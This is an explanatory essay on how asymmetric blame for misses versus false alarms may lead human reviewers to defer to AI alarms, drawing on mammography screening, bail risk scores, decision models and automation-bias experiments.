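# Asymmetric blame and human deference to AI alarms

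## Misses, false alarms and the person who reviews them

Many AI systems raise an alarm and leave a person to decide whether to act on it. Hospitals, courts and companies count on that person to catch the system's mistakes. Asymmetric blame could undermine this check. If reviewers face heavy blame for dismissing an alarm that proves right, and hardly any for confirming one that proves wrong, the safe choice is to confirm every alarm, and their review may add nothing.

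A radiologist in the German breast-screening programme may look at four X-ray images, two of each breast, mark the examination as unsuspicious, and then see an alert on her screen with a suspicious region marked. She can reject the alert or accept it. Accepting it sends the case to a conference of colleagues, which may lead to a recall for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied this arrangement at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Their team included staff of Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software. Among the 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the software, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, leading to 541 recalls and 204 breast cancer diagnoses.

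The alert is an alarm, which is an AI system's output that marks a case as dangerous or abnormal and in need of action. The radiologist is the reviewer, the person who decides whether to act on the alarm. If she rejects it, she overrides the system. A miss is a real threat that nobody acts on, and a false alarm is action, or a call for action, when there was no threat. Her threshold is the probability of a threat above which she acts, which depends on how she weighs a miss against a false alarm.

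In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat the monitoring of an AI system as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until she has enough evidence to intervene. She needs cues that she can see and interpret, and the authority and means to act on them. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A review is an independent check only if the reviewer has evidence or judgement that the AI system lacks and can use it to change the outcome. The German radiologist comes fairly close to this, since she reads the images before any alert appears, although her worklist already tags the examinations that the software rates as clearly normal. Someone who sees only a risk score and a button marked "confirm" has much less to contribute.

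### Why most alarms are false

How often an alarm is right depends on the quality of the system and on the base rate, the share of cases that contain a threat. Suppose a system examines 10,000 cases, 50 of which contain a threat. It catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases.

| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
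| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The system raises about 543 alarms, of which 45, or roughly one in twelve, are real. It catches 90% of the 50 threats, but it also flags 5% of the 9,950 harmless cases, which produces about 498 false alarms.

A reviewer who sees only the system's alarms cannot find the five threats that raised none. If she confirms all 543 alarms, the outcome is the same as if the machine had acted alone. She can improve on that outcome only by dismissing false alarms, and a perfect reviewer would dismiss 92% of all alarms.

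Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general formula. Write π for the base rate and LR for the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a system flags real threats divided by the rate at which it flags harmless cases. Then:

share of alarms that are right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

In the example, π is 0.5% and LR is 90/5, or 18, so 8.3% of alarms are right. For half of them to be right, LR would have to be 199, which means a system that caught 90% of threats could flag no more than about one harmless case in 220. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores does not help. It leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so it cannot separate real threats from harmless cases any better.

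The example's 5% false alarm rate is realistic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 British mammograms. The software wrongly flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer, and the first human reader 4.8%. The example's 90% detection rate is generous. When cancers were counted over 39 months of follow-up, the software had caught 54% of them and the first reader 44%. The German figures are also close to the example. About one in eleven of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, although some of the alerts they rejected may have been right too.

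The same arithmetic applies in criminal courts. American judges use risk scores when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial, and in most places only 2–5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony while awaiting trial. Pollanen puts the likelihood ratio of current tools at about 2 to 6. With a ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" flag for violence is right 11% of the time, so a court that detained everyone flagged would jail nine people to prevent one violent offence. The base rate for all defendants could plausibly be higher, because these figures cover only those whom judges released, and judges may have detained the more dangerous ones. But even if the base rate were 6%, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 16 for a flag to be right half the time.

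### Which errors come to light

A reviewer who dismisses hundreds of alarms will sometimes dismiss a real one, and that error tends to be discovered. In screening programmes, an interval cancer is one found after a clear screen and before the next appointment. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers 18 interval cancers in patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. Eight were found as lumps that could be felt, nine on MRI scans and one by chance on a chest scan, at a median of 239 days after the screen. A miss can therefore be linked to a harmed patient and a date, and the original image is still on file. The dismissed alarm may also be on record, because some institutions permanently store the AI system's findings on the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

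People who reopen such an image know what to look for. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, lay jurors can see it too and are then hard to persuade that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it.

Still, many interval cancers involve no mistake by the reader, and most involve no ignored alarm. When radiologists re-read 46 of them for *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, they classed 17% as plain errors and found nothing suspicious in 41%, even in hindsight. The AI model had marked the right spot in 35%. Among the 18 cancers above, the software had marked the right spot in only three. Ignored alarms are therefore an uncommon kind of miss, but they leave the most damaging record against the radiologist.

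False alarms differ from misses because acting on an alarm often destroys the evidence that would show whether it was right. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Of the defendants denied bail, 0.01% failed to appear in court, typically because they had escaped or died. The rest appeared because they were in jail, so the records don't show which of them would have come to court if released and which would have fled.

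Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of dealing with the gap, from assuming that all of these defendants would have appeared to assuming that none would. Each relies on an assumption that nobody can verify, and the choice among them sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of statistical model did. Researchers call this gap the problem of selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive well beyond criminal justice.

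A similar problem in medicine is overdiagnosis, the detection of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2025), in *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, explain that nobody can tell at diagnosis whether such a condition would have become dangerous, so doctors treat harmless and dangerous ones alike. Overdiagnosis shows up only in statistics on whole populations. Tesser (2026), in *O princípio da precaução nas ações preventivas*, likewise writes that people cannot perceive it. A woman whose surgeon removed a harmless tumour has good reason to think that the operation saved her life, so she has no reason to complain.

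This does not hold for all false alarms. Of the 541 recalls that followed accepted alerts in Germany, 337 ended without a cancer diagnosis, and the programme typically completes such examinations within two weeks, so those women know that the alarm was false. Some false alarms become scandals. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount how the UK Post Office relied on faulty accounting software (not an AI system) and wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who run its local branches, for embezzlement. An accusation of theft concerns the past, so evidence can refute it, and the accused knew that they had taken nothing. Judging a bail decision or early cancer treatment requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which even the person affected does not know.

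Dismissed alarms, by contrast, can still be checked if someone is willing to wait. For *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, researchers in Norway collected mammograms that AI models had scored in the riskiest 5% but two radiologists had read as negative. They counted a woman as free of cancer only after two more clear screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know whether their radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts, and plan to find out after two to three years. A reviewer can therefore learn of a wrong override from a complaint within months, but confirmation that an override was right comes, if at all, years later in a research dataset.

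### Harm, blame and who does the blaming

A reviewer who confirms most alarms isn't necessarily making a mistake, because a low threshold can simply reflect how harmful each error is. In the German study's control group, where radiologists worked without the software, about 15% of recalled women turned out to have cancer, so the radiologists must have recalled some women whose chances of having it were lower still. That seems reasonable, since a missed cancer can be fatal and a recall means a fortnight of worry. An alarm that is right 11% of the time may likewise be ample grounds for another scan, but it may be very poor grounds for jailing someone. Pollanen cites a cost-benefit analysis by the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who put the risk that would justify detention well above 50%.

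The reviewer of the 543 alarms might correctly dismiss 400 false ones but also dismiss three real ones. Judged by harm alone, she improves on the machine as long as one miss is less than about 133 times as bad as one false alarm. But if she hears about the three misses and never about the 400 correct dismissals, her reviewing will seem to her to have done only harm.

Asymmetric blame is heavier blame for a miss than for a false alarm, beyond the real difference in harm. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that points to a further penalty for a miss when the reviewer had dismissed a correct alarm. Members of the public judged a fictional radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided against the radiologist when the story mentioned no AI system, and nearly three-quarters did when an AI system had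 found the bleed, although the patient's injury was no worse.

Who assigns the blame also matters. Legal blame comes through courts and damages, and in radiology it falls mostly on misses. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a British review in which most claims against radiologists alleged a missed or delayed tumour diagnosis. Who decides liability varies by country. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) contrast lay jurors in the United States with court-appointed experts in other systems. Professional blame comes from colleagues, employers and licensing bodies, and public blame comes from the press and politicians.

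A person can face one kind of blame without facing another. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so a judge who releases a defendant who then kills someone has to worry about press coverage and perhaps an election, but not damages. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who blamed management in the Post Office case. Evidence about one kind of blame is therefore weak evidence about another, and a change in liability law would not by itself change what newspapers print.

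Researchers disagree about why reviewers defer to an AI system even when their own evidence contradicts it. Some think reviewers defer to avoid blame. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown University, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Others attribute deference to inattention and saving effort. On this view, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, would lead people to defer even if nobody ever blamed them. Still others hold that deferring is often right, because a reviewer who follows a system more accurate than herself will make fewer errors than one who trusts her own judgement.

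## The case that blame makes reviewers defer

A diligent reviewer with no great faith in an AI system may still confirm alarms she believes to be false if she expects a wrong override to leave her far worse off than a wrong confirmation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modelled this mathematically. In their model, a machine advises a person on a choice between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant or ordering a test, and a risky one, such as releasing the defendant or sending the patient home. The machine and the person each have some information that the other lacks, so the person's judgement is useful. Advice to take the safe action corresponds to an alarm, and advice to take the risky one to silence.

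Ordinarily, advice like this cannot make decisions worse on average, because someone who interprets it correctly will give it the weight it deserves. McLaughlin and Spiess add the assumption that the person suffers an extra loss if she goes against the advice and turns out to be wrong. They call her preferences recommendation-dependent because the same error hurts her more when the machine advised against it.

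### How the penalty lowers the threshold

Let a false alarm cost c1 and a miss cost c2, and let p be the probability of a threat given everything the reviewer knows, including the fact that the machine raised an alarm. If she acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c1. If she does nothing, it is p × c2. The two are equal when

p = c1 / (c1 + c2)

and above that value acting is cheaper. With c1 = 1 and c2 = 4, the threshold is 20%.

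Now suppose that a miss after a dismissed alarm brings her an extra penalty, D. Dismissing the alarm has an expected cost to her of p × (c2 + D), so her threshold falls to

c1 / (c1 + c2 + D)

The reviewer's threshold falls to 5% if D is 15 and to 1% if D is 95. The best threshold for society stays at 20%, because only the reviewer bears D. A missed tumour harms the patient just as much whether or not the machine marked it.

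An alarm thus improves her decisions by giving her evidence, which raises p, but worsens them by lowering the threshold she compares p to. Someone who acts more often after an alarm may just have learned something from it, so a high rate of agreement with the machine doesn't by itself show that she is deferring.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, for a given machine, a larger penalty can only increase or leave unchanged both how often the reviewer follows the advice and the cost to society. As the penalty grows without limit, she overrides the machine only when she is certain, so she stops making errors that go against it. The effect is strongest in hard cases. A reviewer who can be sure of the answer ignores the penalty because she won't make an error, but one who is likely to be wrong whatever she does has good reason to follow the machine.

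A risk score can have much the same effect as explicit advice, because people tend to read a high score as a recommendation to act. The penalty may then grow with the score. If D is 20 times the score, the penalty for dismissing a case rises from 5 at a score of 25% to 15 at a score of 75%, and the threshold falls from 10% to 5%.

### One hundred alarms

Suppose the reviewer uses their own evidence to sort 100 alarms into three groups. Twenty have a 60% chance of being a real threat, 30 have a 10% chance and 50 have a 2% chance, so on average 16 of the 100 are real. The loss is still 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss.

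| Extra penalty D | Threshold | Overrides | False alarms acted on | Misses | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| 15 | 5% | 50 | 35 | 1 | 39 |
| 95 | 1% | 0 | 84 | 0 | 84 |

Without the extra penalty, she acts on the 20 likely threats and dismisses the other 80 alarms. Eight of the 20 are false alarms, for a loss of 8. She misses four threats among the 80, three from the middle group and one from the lowest, for a loss of 16.

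With D at 15, she also acts on the middle group. That prevents three misses, which lowers the social cost by 12, but it adds 27 false alarms, which raise it by 27. She still benefits from the change. If she had kept dismissing 80 alarms, her four misses would have brought penalties of 60 on top of the social cost of 24, for a total of 84. Acting on the middle group lowers her total to 54.

With D at 95, she confirms every alarm, so her review adds nothing. The outcome is worse than if everyone had ignored the alarms, which would have led to 16 misses at 4 each, or 64. Her record would not raise suspicion, because she has missed nothing that the machine flagged.

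McLaughlin and Spiess show more generally that a recommendation can do more harm than good when the penalty is very large and the recommendation is based on much less information than the person has. She then follows advice only loosely related to the right answer and ignores her own better information.

The harm from the penalty depends heavily on how often the alarms are right. In the paper's main illustration, person and machine each see a random number between 0 and 1, and a threat exists when the two numbers add up to at least 1. The machine raises an alarm if its number is above one half. With the two kinds of error weighted 1 and 4, a person working alone would incur an average loss of 0.40 per case, and the machine's advice would halve that to 0.20. Even an unlimited penalty for wrongly dismissing an alarm would raise the average loss only to 0.225, so she would keep most of the benefit.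 Three-quarters of the alarms in that illustration are real, so she loses little by confirming them all. In the example of 100 alarms, only 16 are real, and almost all she can contribute comes from overriding alarms. The penalty therefore does the most harm where threats are rare and most alarms are false, as in cancer screening or the prediction of violent crime.

### Over-caution and deference

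Blame can also make a reviewer too cautious without making her defer. Suppose people blame her too heavily for every miss, whether or not a machine gave a warning. Call this general penalty B. Her threshold is then c1 / (c1 + c2 + B) in all cases. If B is 15, she confirms the same 50 of the 100 alarms as a reviewer who faces a penalty of 15 only for dismissing alarms, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching how they handle alarms.

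Over-cautious and deferential reviewers differ when the machine raises no alarm. Imagine two patients, each with a 10% chance of cancer after the reviewer has considered all the evidence, including the machine's output. The machine flagged only one of them. A reviewer who weighs errors as society does would recall neither. An over-cautious reviewer with a threshold of 5% would recall both. A deferential reviewer would recall only the flagged patient, because her threshold is 5% after an alarm and 20% otherwise.

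Heavier blame pushes the two reviewers towards opposite extremes. The machine no longer influences the over-cautious one, who ends up acting on every case, including those it passed as normal. The deferential one ends up confirming every alarm, so her review doesn't change what happens to the people the machine flags.

Long before they had AI systems, doctors practised defensive medicine, choosing tests and treatments to reduce legal risk rather than to benefit the patient. Evidence of this supports the claim that blame causes over-caution. It is only indirect evidence that blame causes deference, because it shows just that fear of blame can change professional decisions. To show deference, a researcher would have to compare cases that look equally dangerous to the reviewer but differ in the AI's output.

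The two effects can also occur together. If B is 5 and D is 10, the reviewer's threshold is 10% without an alarm and 5% with one. Removing the extra penalty for overriding would raise her threshold for alarms only to 10%, so she would still be twice as cautious as she should be.

### Cover from a silent machine

McLaughlin and Spiess include a mirror image of D. Suppose that the machine raises no alarm, the reviewer acts anyway and there turns out to be no threat. If this brings her an extra penalty E, her threshold for acting on her own initiative rises to

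(c1 + E) / (c1 + c2 + E)

With E at 5, the threshold is 60%. A radiologist who thought a patient had a 50% chance of cancer would then send her home because the software had found nothing, although the best threshold is still 20%.

McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller than D in many workplaces. But a silent machine can also give the reviewer an excuse. They note that a doctor may feel more justified in taking a risk when the algorithm agrees. Their formula leaves the cost of such a miss at c2, but it can easily be extended. If the blame for a miss falls by K when the machine missed it too, the threshold for acting without an alarm is c1 / (c1 + c2 − K). When K is 2, the threshold is 33%. When K is 4, the reviewer feels no cost from a miss that the machine also made, so she would act without an alarm only if she were certain.

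A reviewer has this kind of cover if they can answer criticism of a miss by pointing out that the software didn't flag the threat either, even if nobody complains about false alarms. Human reviewers are also most useful for these threats, because the software has already classified them as harmless.

A reviewer with both a large D and a large K would confirm nearly every alarm and accept nearly every silence, so her decisions would almost always match the machine's output.

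### When more evidence is worth having

A reviewer has a reason to gather more evidence only if some result could change her decision. Suppose she can check an alarm against older records, and the check flags 90% of real threats and 10% of harmless cases. If an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, a worrying result raises that probability to 50% and a reassuring one lowers it to 1.2%.

With no extra penalty and a threshold of 20%, she would confirm the alarm after a worrying result and dismiss it after a reassuring one, so the check is useful to her. With D at 95 and a threshold of 1%, she would confirm the alarm after either result. The check would still reduce society's expected loss by 0.77 compared with confirming the alarm outright, but it would not reduce hers, so she has no reason to spend even a minute on it.

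The table gives the value of this check to the reviewer for each alarm, before subtracting her time and effort.

| Chance of a threat | No extra penalty | D = 15 | D = 95 | D = 995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0 |

Blame can raise the value of evidence as well as lower it. With D at 15, the check is worth more than twice as much to the reviewer on the middle group as it was without a penalty, because a reassuring result lets her safely dismiss an alarm she would otherwise have confirmed. Even with D at 95, she would want to check the least likely alarms, since a reassuring result lowers their probability to 0.2% and she could then override most of them again. The check becomes worthless for all three groups only when the penalty is enormous. So the argument that blame stops reviewers from looking is sound if the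 penalty is very heavy or the available evidence is weak. A moderate penalty could make a reviewer more careful if she has a good, easy way to check.

For reasons unrelated to blame, people may also stop looking for evidence. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person may accept an AI system's answer even when her own would be more accurate, because the gain is not worth the effort of working it out. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) examines whether saving effort in this way makes the final decision worse. In its model, a decision-maker receives advice from an AI system and then chooses how much more evidence to gather, given the effort it takes. The paper proves that if there are only two possible states of the world, such as threat and no threat, the advice never lowers the average quality of her decisions compared with having no AI system. She may gather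 less evidence, but what she learns from the advice at least makes up for it.

That proof requires each outcome to have the same value to her whatever the machine advised, and the extra penalty for overriding breaks this condition. So in a simple choice between threat and no threat, a reviewer who saves effort sensibly does at least as well with the machine as without it, and only something like the penalty can make her decisions worse.

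The guarantee fails when there are three possible states. Chen and colleagues give the example of a treatment that greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps mildly ill ones and harms a third group. An AI system identifies severe cases perfectly. The doctor treats those patients and stops testing the rest, so the mildly ill go untreated, and the quality of decisions falls by 17.6% even though nobody blames anyone. Many real alarms are closer to this example than to a choice between two states, since an abnormality on a scan may be an aggressive tumour, a slow-growing one or nothing.

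### Where the penalty could come from

McLaughlin and Spiess offer two grounds for assuming an extra penalty. The first is institutional. A bad outcome can lead to an audit or a lawsuit, where a decision that went against a recommendation is harder to defend. An American doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she did not depart from accepted practice. Evaluators of judges are supposed to assess the reasoning in their opinions, not how cases turned out, but they often know the outcome, and it may affect their view of the reasoning. A manager whose new employee performs badly can more easily explain the hire if the pre-employment test recommended it.

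On this account, the penalties are unequal because few people notice when a reviewer is wrongly cautious. An unnecessary test may draw an objection from an insurer but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. A rejected applicant or jailed defendant never gets the chance to prove the decision wrong. D is therefore likely to be large where E is small.

In a separate model, *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) has a doctor choose between a standard treatment, which shields her from liability, and a nonstandard one, which suits some patients better. Based on their understanding of current American legal practice, Dai and Singh assume that if the nonstandard treatment harms the patient, the doctor faces more liability when the AI system advised against it than if she had used no AI system, and less when the AI system recommended it. Their assumptions therefore include both an extra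 penalty for overriding the AI system and protection for agreeing with it. They also encourage her to choose the standard treatment in general, because it protects her whatever the AI system advises, and this resembles over-caution more than deference.

The other reason is psychological. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) explain in *Gains, Losses, and Judges* that losses hurt people more than forgone gains, which psychologists call loss aversion, and that what counts as a loss depends on a starting point. McLaughlin and Spiess suppose that the machine's recommendation sets this starting point. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the recommendation then feels a loss compared with what would have happened had she followed it. If she is right to override it, she feels a gain, but it counts for less.

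From this they derive the size of the penalties. If losses count λ times as much as gains, then

D = (λ − 1) × c2 and E = (λ − 1) × c1

With λ at 2 and the same error costs as before, D is 4 and E is 1. The threshold is 11% after an alarm and 33% after a silence. The distortion is clear, but it would not change any decision on the 100 alarms, because the middle group, at 10%, is still just below the threshold. Losses would have to count 4.75 times as much as gains to bring the threshold after an alarm down to 5%, and almost 25 times as much to bring it down to 1%. Loss aversion may well make a reviewer defer more to the machine, but on these numbers it is unlikely to eliminate her overrides. Lawsuits, dismissal and public disgrace could plausibly produce a penalty large enough to do that.

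The two grounds also have different implications for policy. Loss aversion would affect a reviewer even if nobody else ever discovered her errors, so a law that shielded her from lawsuits would not remove it. Loss aversion also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* finds that recommendations to bail judges in Kentucky had effects consistent with a change in the consequences judges faced for certain decisions, but those consequences could be criticism from others or the judges' own regret.

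### How large the penalty is, and what could offset it

McLaughlin and Spiess assume the extra penalty and do not measure it. Their theorems show which way it pushes decisions, but whether it changes many of them depends on how large D is compared with the cost of a miss. A rough guess can be made from the Brown University experiment with the missed brain bleed, where the share of participants siding against the radiologist was about a third higher when an AI system had found the bleed. If a radiologist's cost from a miss rose in the same proportion, it would go from 4 to about 5.3. D would then be about 1.3 and the threshold would fall from 20% to about 16%, which again changes nothing in the 100 alarms. But her decisions depend on the penalty she expects, and she may fear losing her career more than losing in court. For the check to disappear, as in the strong version of the blame account,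 penalties would have to be dozens of times larger than this guess.

Another assumption is that the reviewer would weigh errors correctly without the penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if she doesn't, the penalty may improve her decisions. Suppose she carelessly treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, so her threshold is 50%. A penalty of 3 for wrongly dismissing an alarm would lower it to 20%, the correct level. Hospitals and courts punish missed warnings partly because they worry about reviewers like this.

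The penalty in the main model also applies only if the override turns out to be wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a variant in which every override carries a penalty, d, even if it was right. The reviewer might have to fill in a form or justify herself to a supervisor. The threshold is then (c1 − d) / (c1 + c2), and a d of only 0.75 lowers it to 5%, the same effect as a penalty of 15 that applies only to misses. If the nuisance of overriding is worse for her than confirming a false alarm, she will confirm even an alarm that she knows to be false. Someone who saw only her decisions might mistake her dislike of the form for fear of a lawsuit.

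Blame for following the machine pulls the other way. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, study a federal rule of 2024 that bars American healthcare providers who receive federal funds from using clinical algorithms in a discriminatory way. They model it as a liability for a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from a system that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. If the system's accuracy stays the same, this liability makes her consult it for fewer patients in that group. In the terms used here, a penalty F for confirming a false alarm changes the threshold to

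(c1 + F) / (c1 + F + c2 + D)

If D is 15, an F of 3.75 restores the threshold to 20%. Blame can therefore be heavy without distorting her decisions, as long as the added penalties for the two errors are proportional to the harm they do. This is hard to arrange in practice because nobody can penalise a false alarm that goes undiscovered.

Not everyone who fears being judged has a reason to agree with the machine. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) argues that people's concern for how others see them could plausibly raise or lower their use of AI. For example, a specialist who wants to look competent may not want colleagues to see her rely on software.

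Some reviewers can also escape the penalty by not consulting the AI system. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the advice always arrives, and the system's designer decides whether to use remedies such as withholding it in doubtful cases. In Dai and Singh's model, a doctor can choose not to consult the system, which leaves no recommendation for a court to hold against her. They find that she may avoid it in the more uncertain cases, where it could have helped, and use it where she is already fairly sure of the answer. Greater accuracy can make her avoid it more, because it raises her expected liability if she consults the system and then disregards its advice.

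## The case that inattention and effort explain deference

People also defer to machines when they have little blame to fear. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students and a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the computer made mistakes and that the gauges did not. The computer failed to announce six of the 100 events, and they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without the computer. Another six times, the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of those instructions.

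The students with the computer underestimated it, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right about 94%. They expected almost one instruction in five to be wrong and had accurate gauges in front of them, but they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. The computer did help them overall. They responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it.

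Psychologists who study such errors mostly attribute them to inattention. Checking is tiring, and it is hard to keep up when the machine is usually right and checks almost never find anything. On this view, a reviewer who confirms an alarm has stopped looking closely, often without noticing, and isn't weighing a lawsuit against an unnecessary scan. If so, a new liability rule would change little, and hospitals and courts would do better to cut reviewers' caseloads or make alarms easier to check.

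### Complacency and automation bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey wrote the classic synthesis of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, in 2010. They define complacency as monitoring a machine less closely than one should, and say it appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias affects decisions, when someone follows a machine's wrong instruction or overlooks a problem because the machine gave no alert. They trace both to how people divide their attention. They found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice does not eliminate complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

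Work with AI systems often encourages complacency. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, describe employers who expect staff to decide faster once they have algorithmic support, but also to check the system's suggestions and answer for the result. They note that complacency is especially likely when people only watch a system and step in if something goes wrong. In a laboratory study they cite, participants had to spot faulty advice from a system that had worked well until then, and all of them were complacent to some extent.

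### Clinicians and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

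| Experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more dangerous than it was, which is equivalent to confirming a false alarm. The same pattern appears in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). When software wrongly marked an aneurysm on a brain scan, inexperienced readers went from calling the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings to doing so in 7 of 30. Very experienced readers stayed at 19 of 30.

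These experiments put no patient at risk and exposed nobody to a lawsuit, so they support the attention view. But the size of the effect in the mammogram study probably doesn't carry over to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the radiologists were responding to invented advice.

A test of real software gave milder results. In Beijing, researchers had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals look for a torn ligament on 200 knee scans, once with the software and once without, two weeks apart. With it, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% and their average reading time fell from 14 seconds to 9.4. In 132 of the 8,000 readings, a clinician who had been right alone followed the software and got the scan wrong. Those were only 1.7% of readings, but almost half of the mistakes clinicians made with the software's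 help. When the software was wrong about a scan that a clinician could read correctly alone, the clinician followed it about a quarter of the time.

The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all of them denied that the software had misled them. Someone who confirms alarms out of fear would presumably know it, although she might not admit it, so the interviews fit lapses of attention somewhat better than fear.

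Cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too, so a person can agree with a wrong machine without deferring to it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared consultations in which doctors could see the AI system's wrong diagnosis with consultations in which the system ran hidden in the background. Doctors made the same mistake as the system in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see its diagnosis and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant. Studies without such a comparison will tend to overstate how much people defer.

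Inattention doesn't explain some of the clinical evidence well. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before reading the image. In another 180 cases they read the image first and then saw the wrong advice, and in 61 of these they changed a correct reading. They had already done the work by then, so keeping their own answer would have taken no effort. They may have thought the software was more likely to be right, or disliked being on record against it. AuntMinnieEurope reports that heatmaps showing what the software had responded to in the image roughly halved both rates, so many radiologists seem to reject bad advice if they can easily see what it is based on.

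In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined mammograms without software, then with it six weeks later. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports the results for 60 cases. When the software missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. When it marked something on a healthy breast, they correctly cleared 39% of the women, up from 21% without it. The readers were deferring to the software when it failed to mark a cancer, but not when it raised a false alarm.

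Low scores may explain part of this. On one healthy woman's breast examination, the software marked three spots with scores between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read the images without the software, but only two did after seeing the marks. A mark with a low score may reassure readers more than it alarms them.

The readers' eyes moved only slightly less over the cancers that the software had missed, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 when they read alone, yet detection fell by almost half. They may well have looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them, rather than failing to look at them.

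### Accepting advice worse than one's own judgement

The effort model in *When Thinking Pays Off* gives an exact condition for accepting an AI system's answer instead of working one out. Let a right answer earn the reviewer r, let a wrong one cost her w, and let working out her own take effort worth e. She accepts the system's answer when

chance that the system is right ≥ chance that she would be right − e / (r + w)

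If r and w are both 1 and e is 0.1, the last term is 5 percentage points. In that case, someone who would be right 80% of the time on her own accepts advice that is right only 75% of the time, even if she knows both figures exactly.

In this model, heavier blame makes her defer less, because it falls on her whether the mistake was hers or the machine's. If the penalty for any wrong answer rises from 1 to 9, the last term shrinks to 1 point, and she works out her own answer unless the system is right at least 79% of the time.

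The result reverses if the added blame falls only on mistakes she makes on her own. Suppose the penalty for such a mistake is D larger than the penalty for accepting a wrong answer from the system. The last term becomes (e + (1 − her chance of being right) × D) / (r + w). With D at 1 and the other numbers at their original values, this term is 15 points, so she accepts advice that is right only 65% of the time. Effort and blame then both push a tired reviewer in a litigious hospital toward agreeing with the machine.

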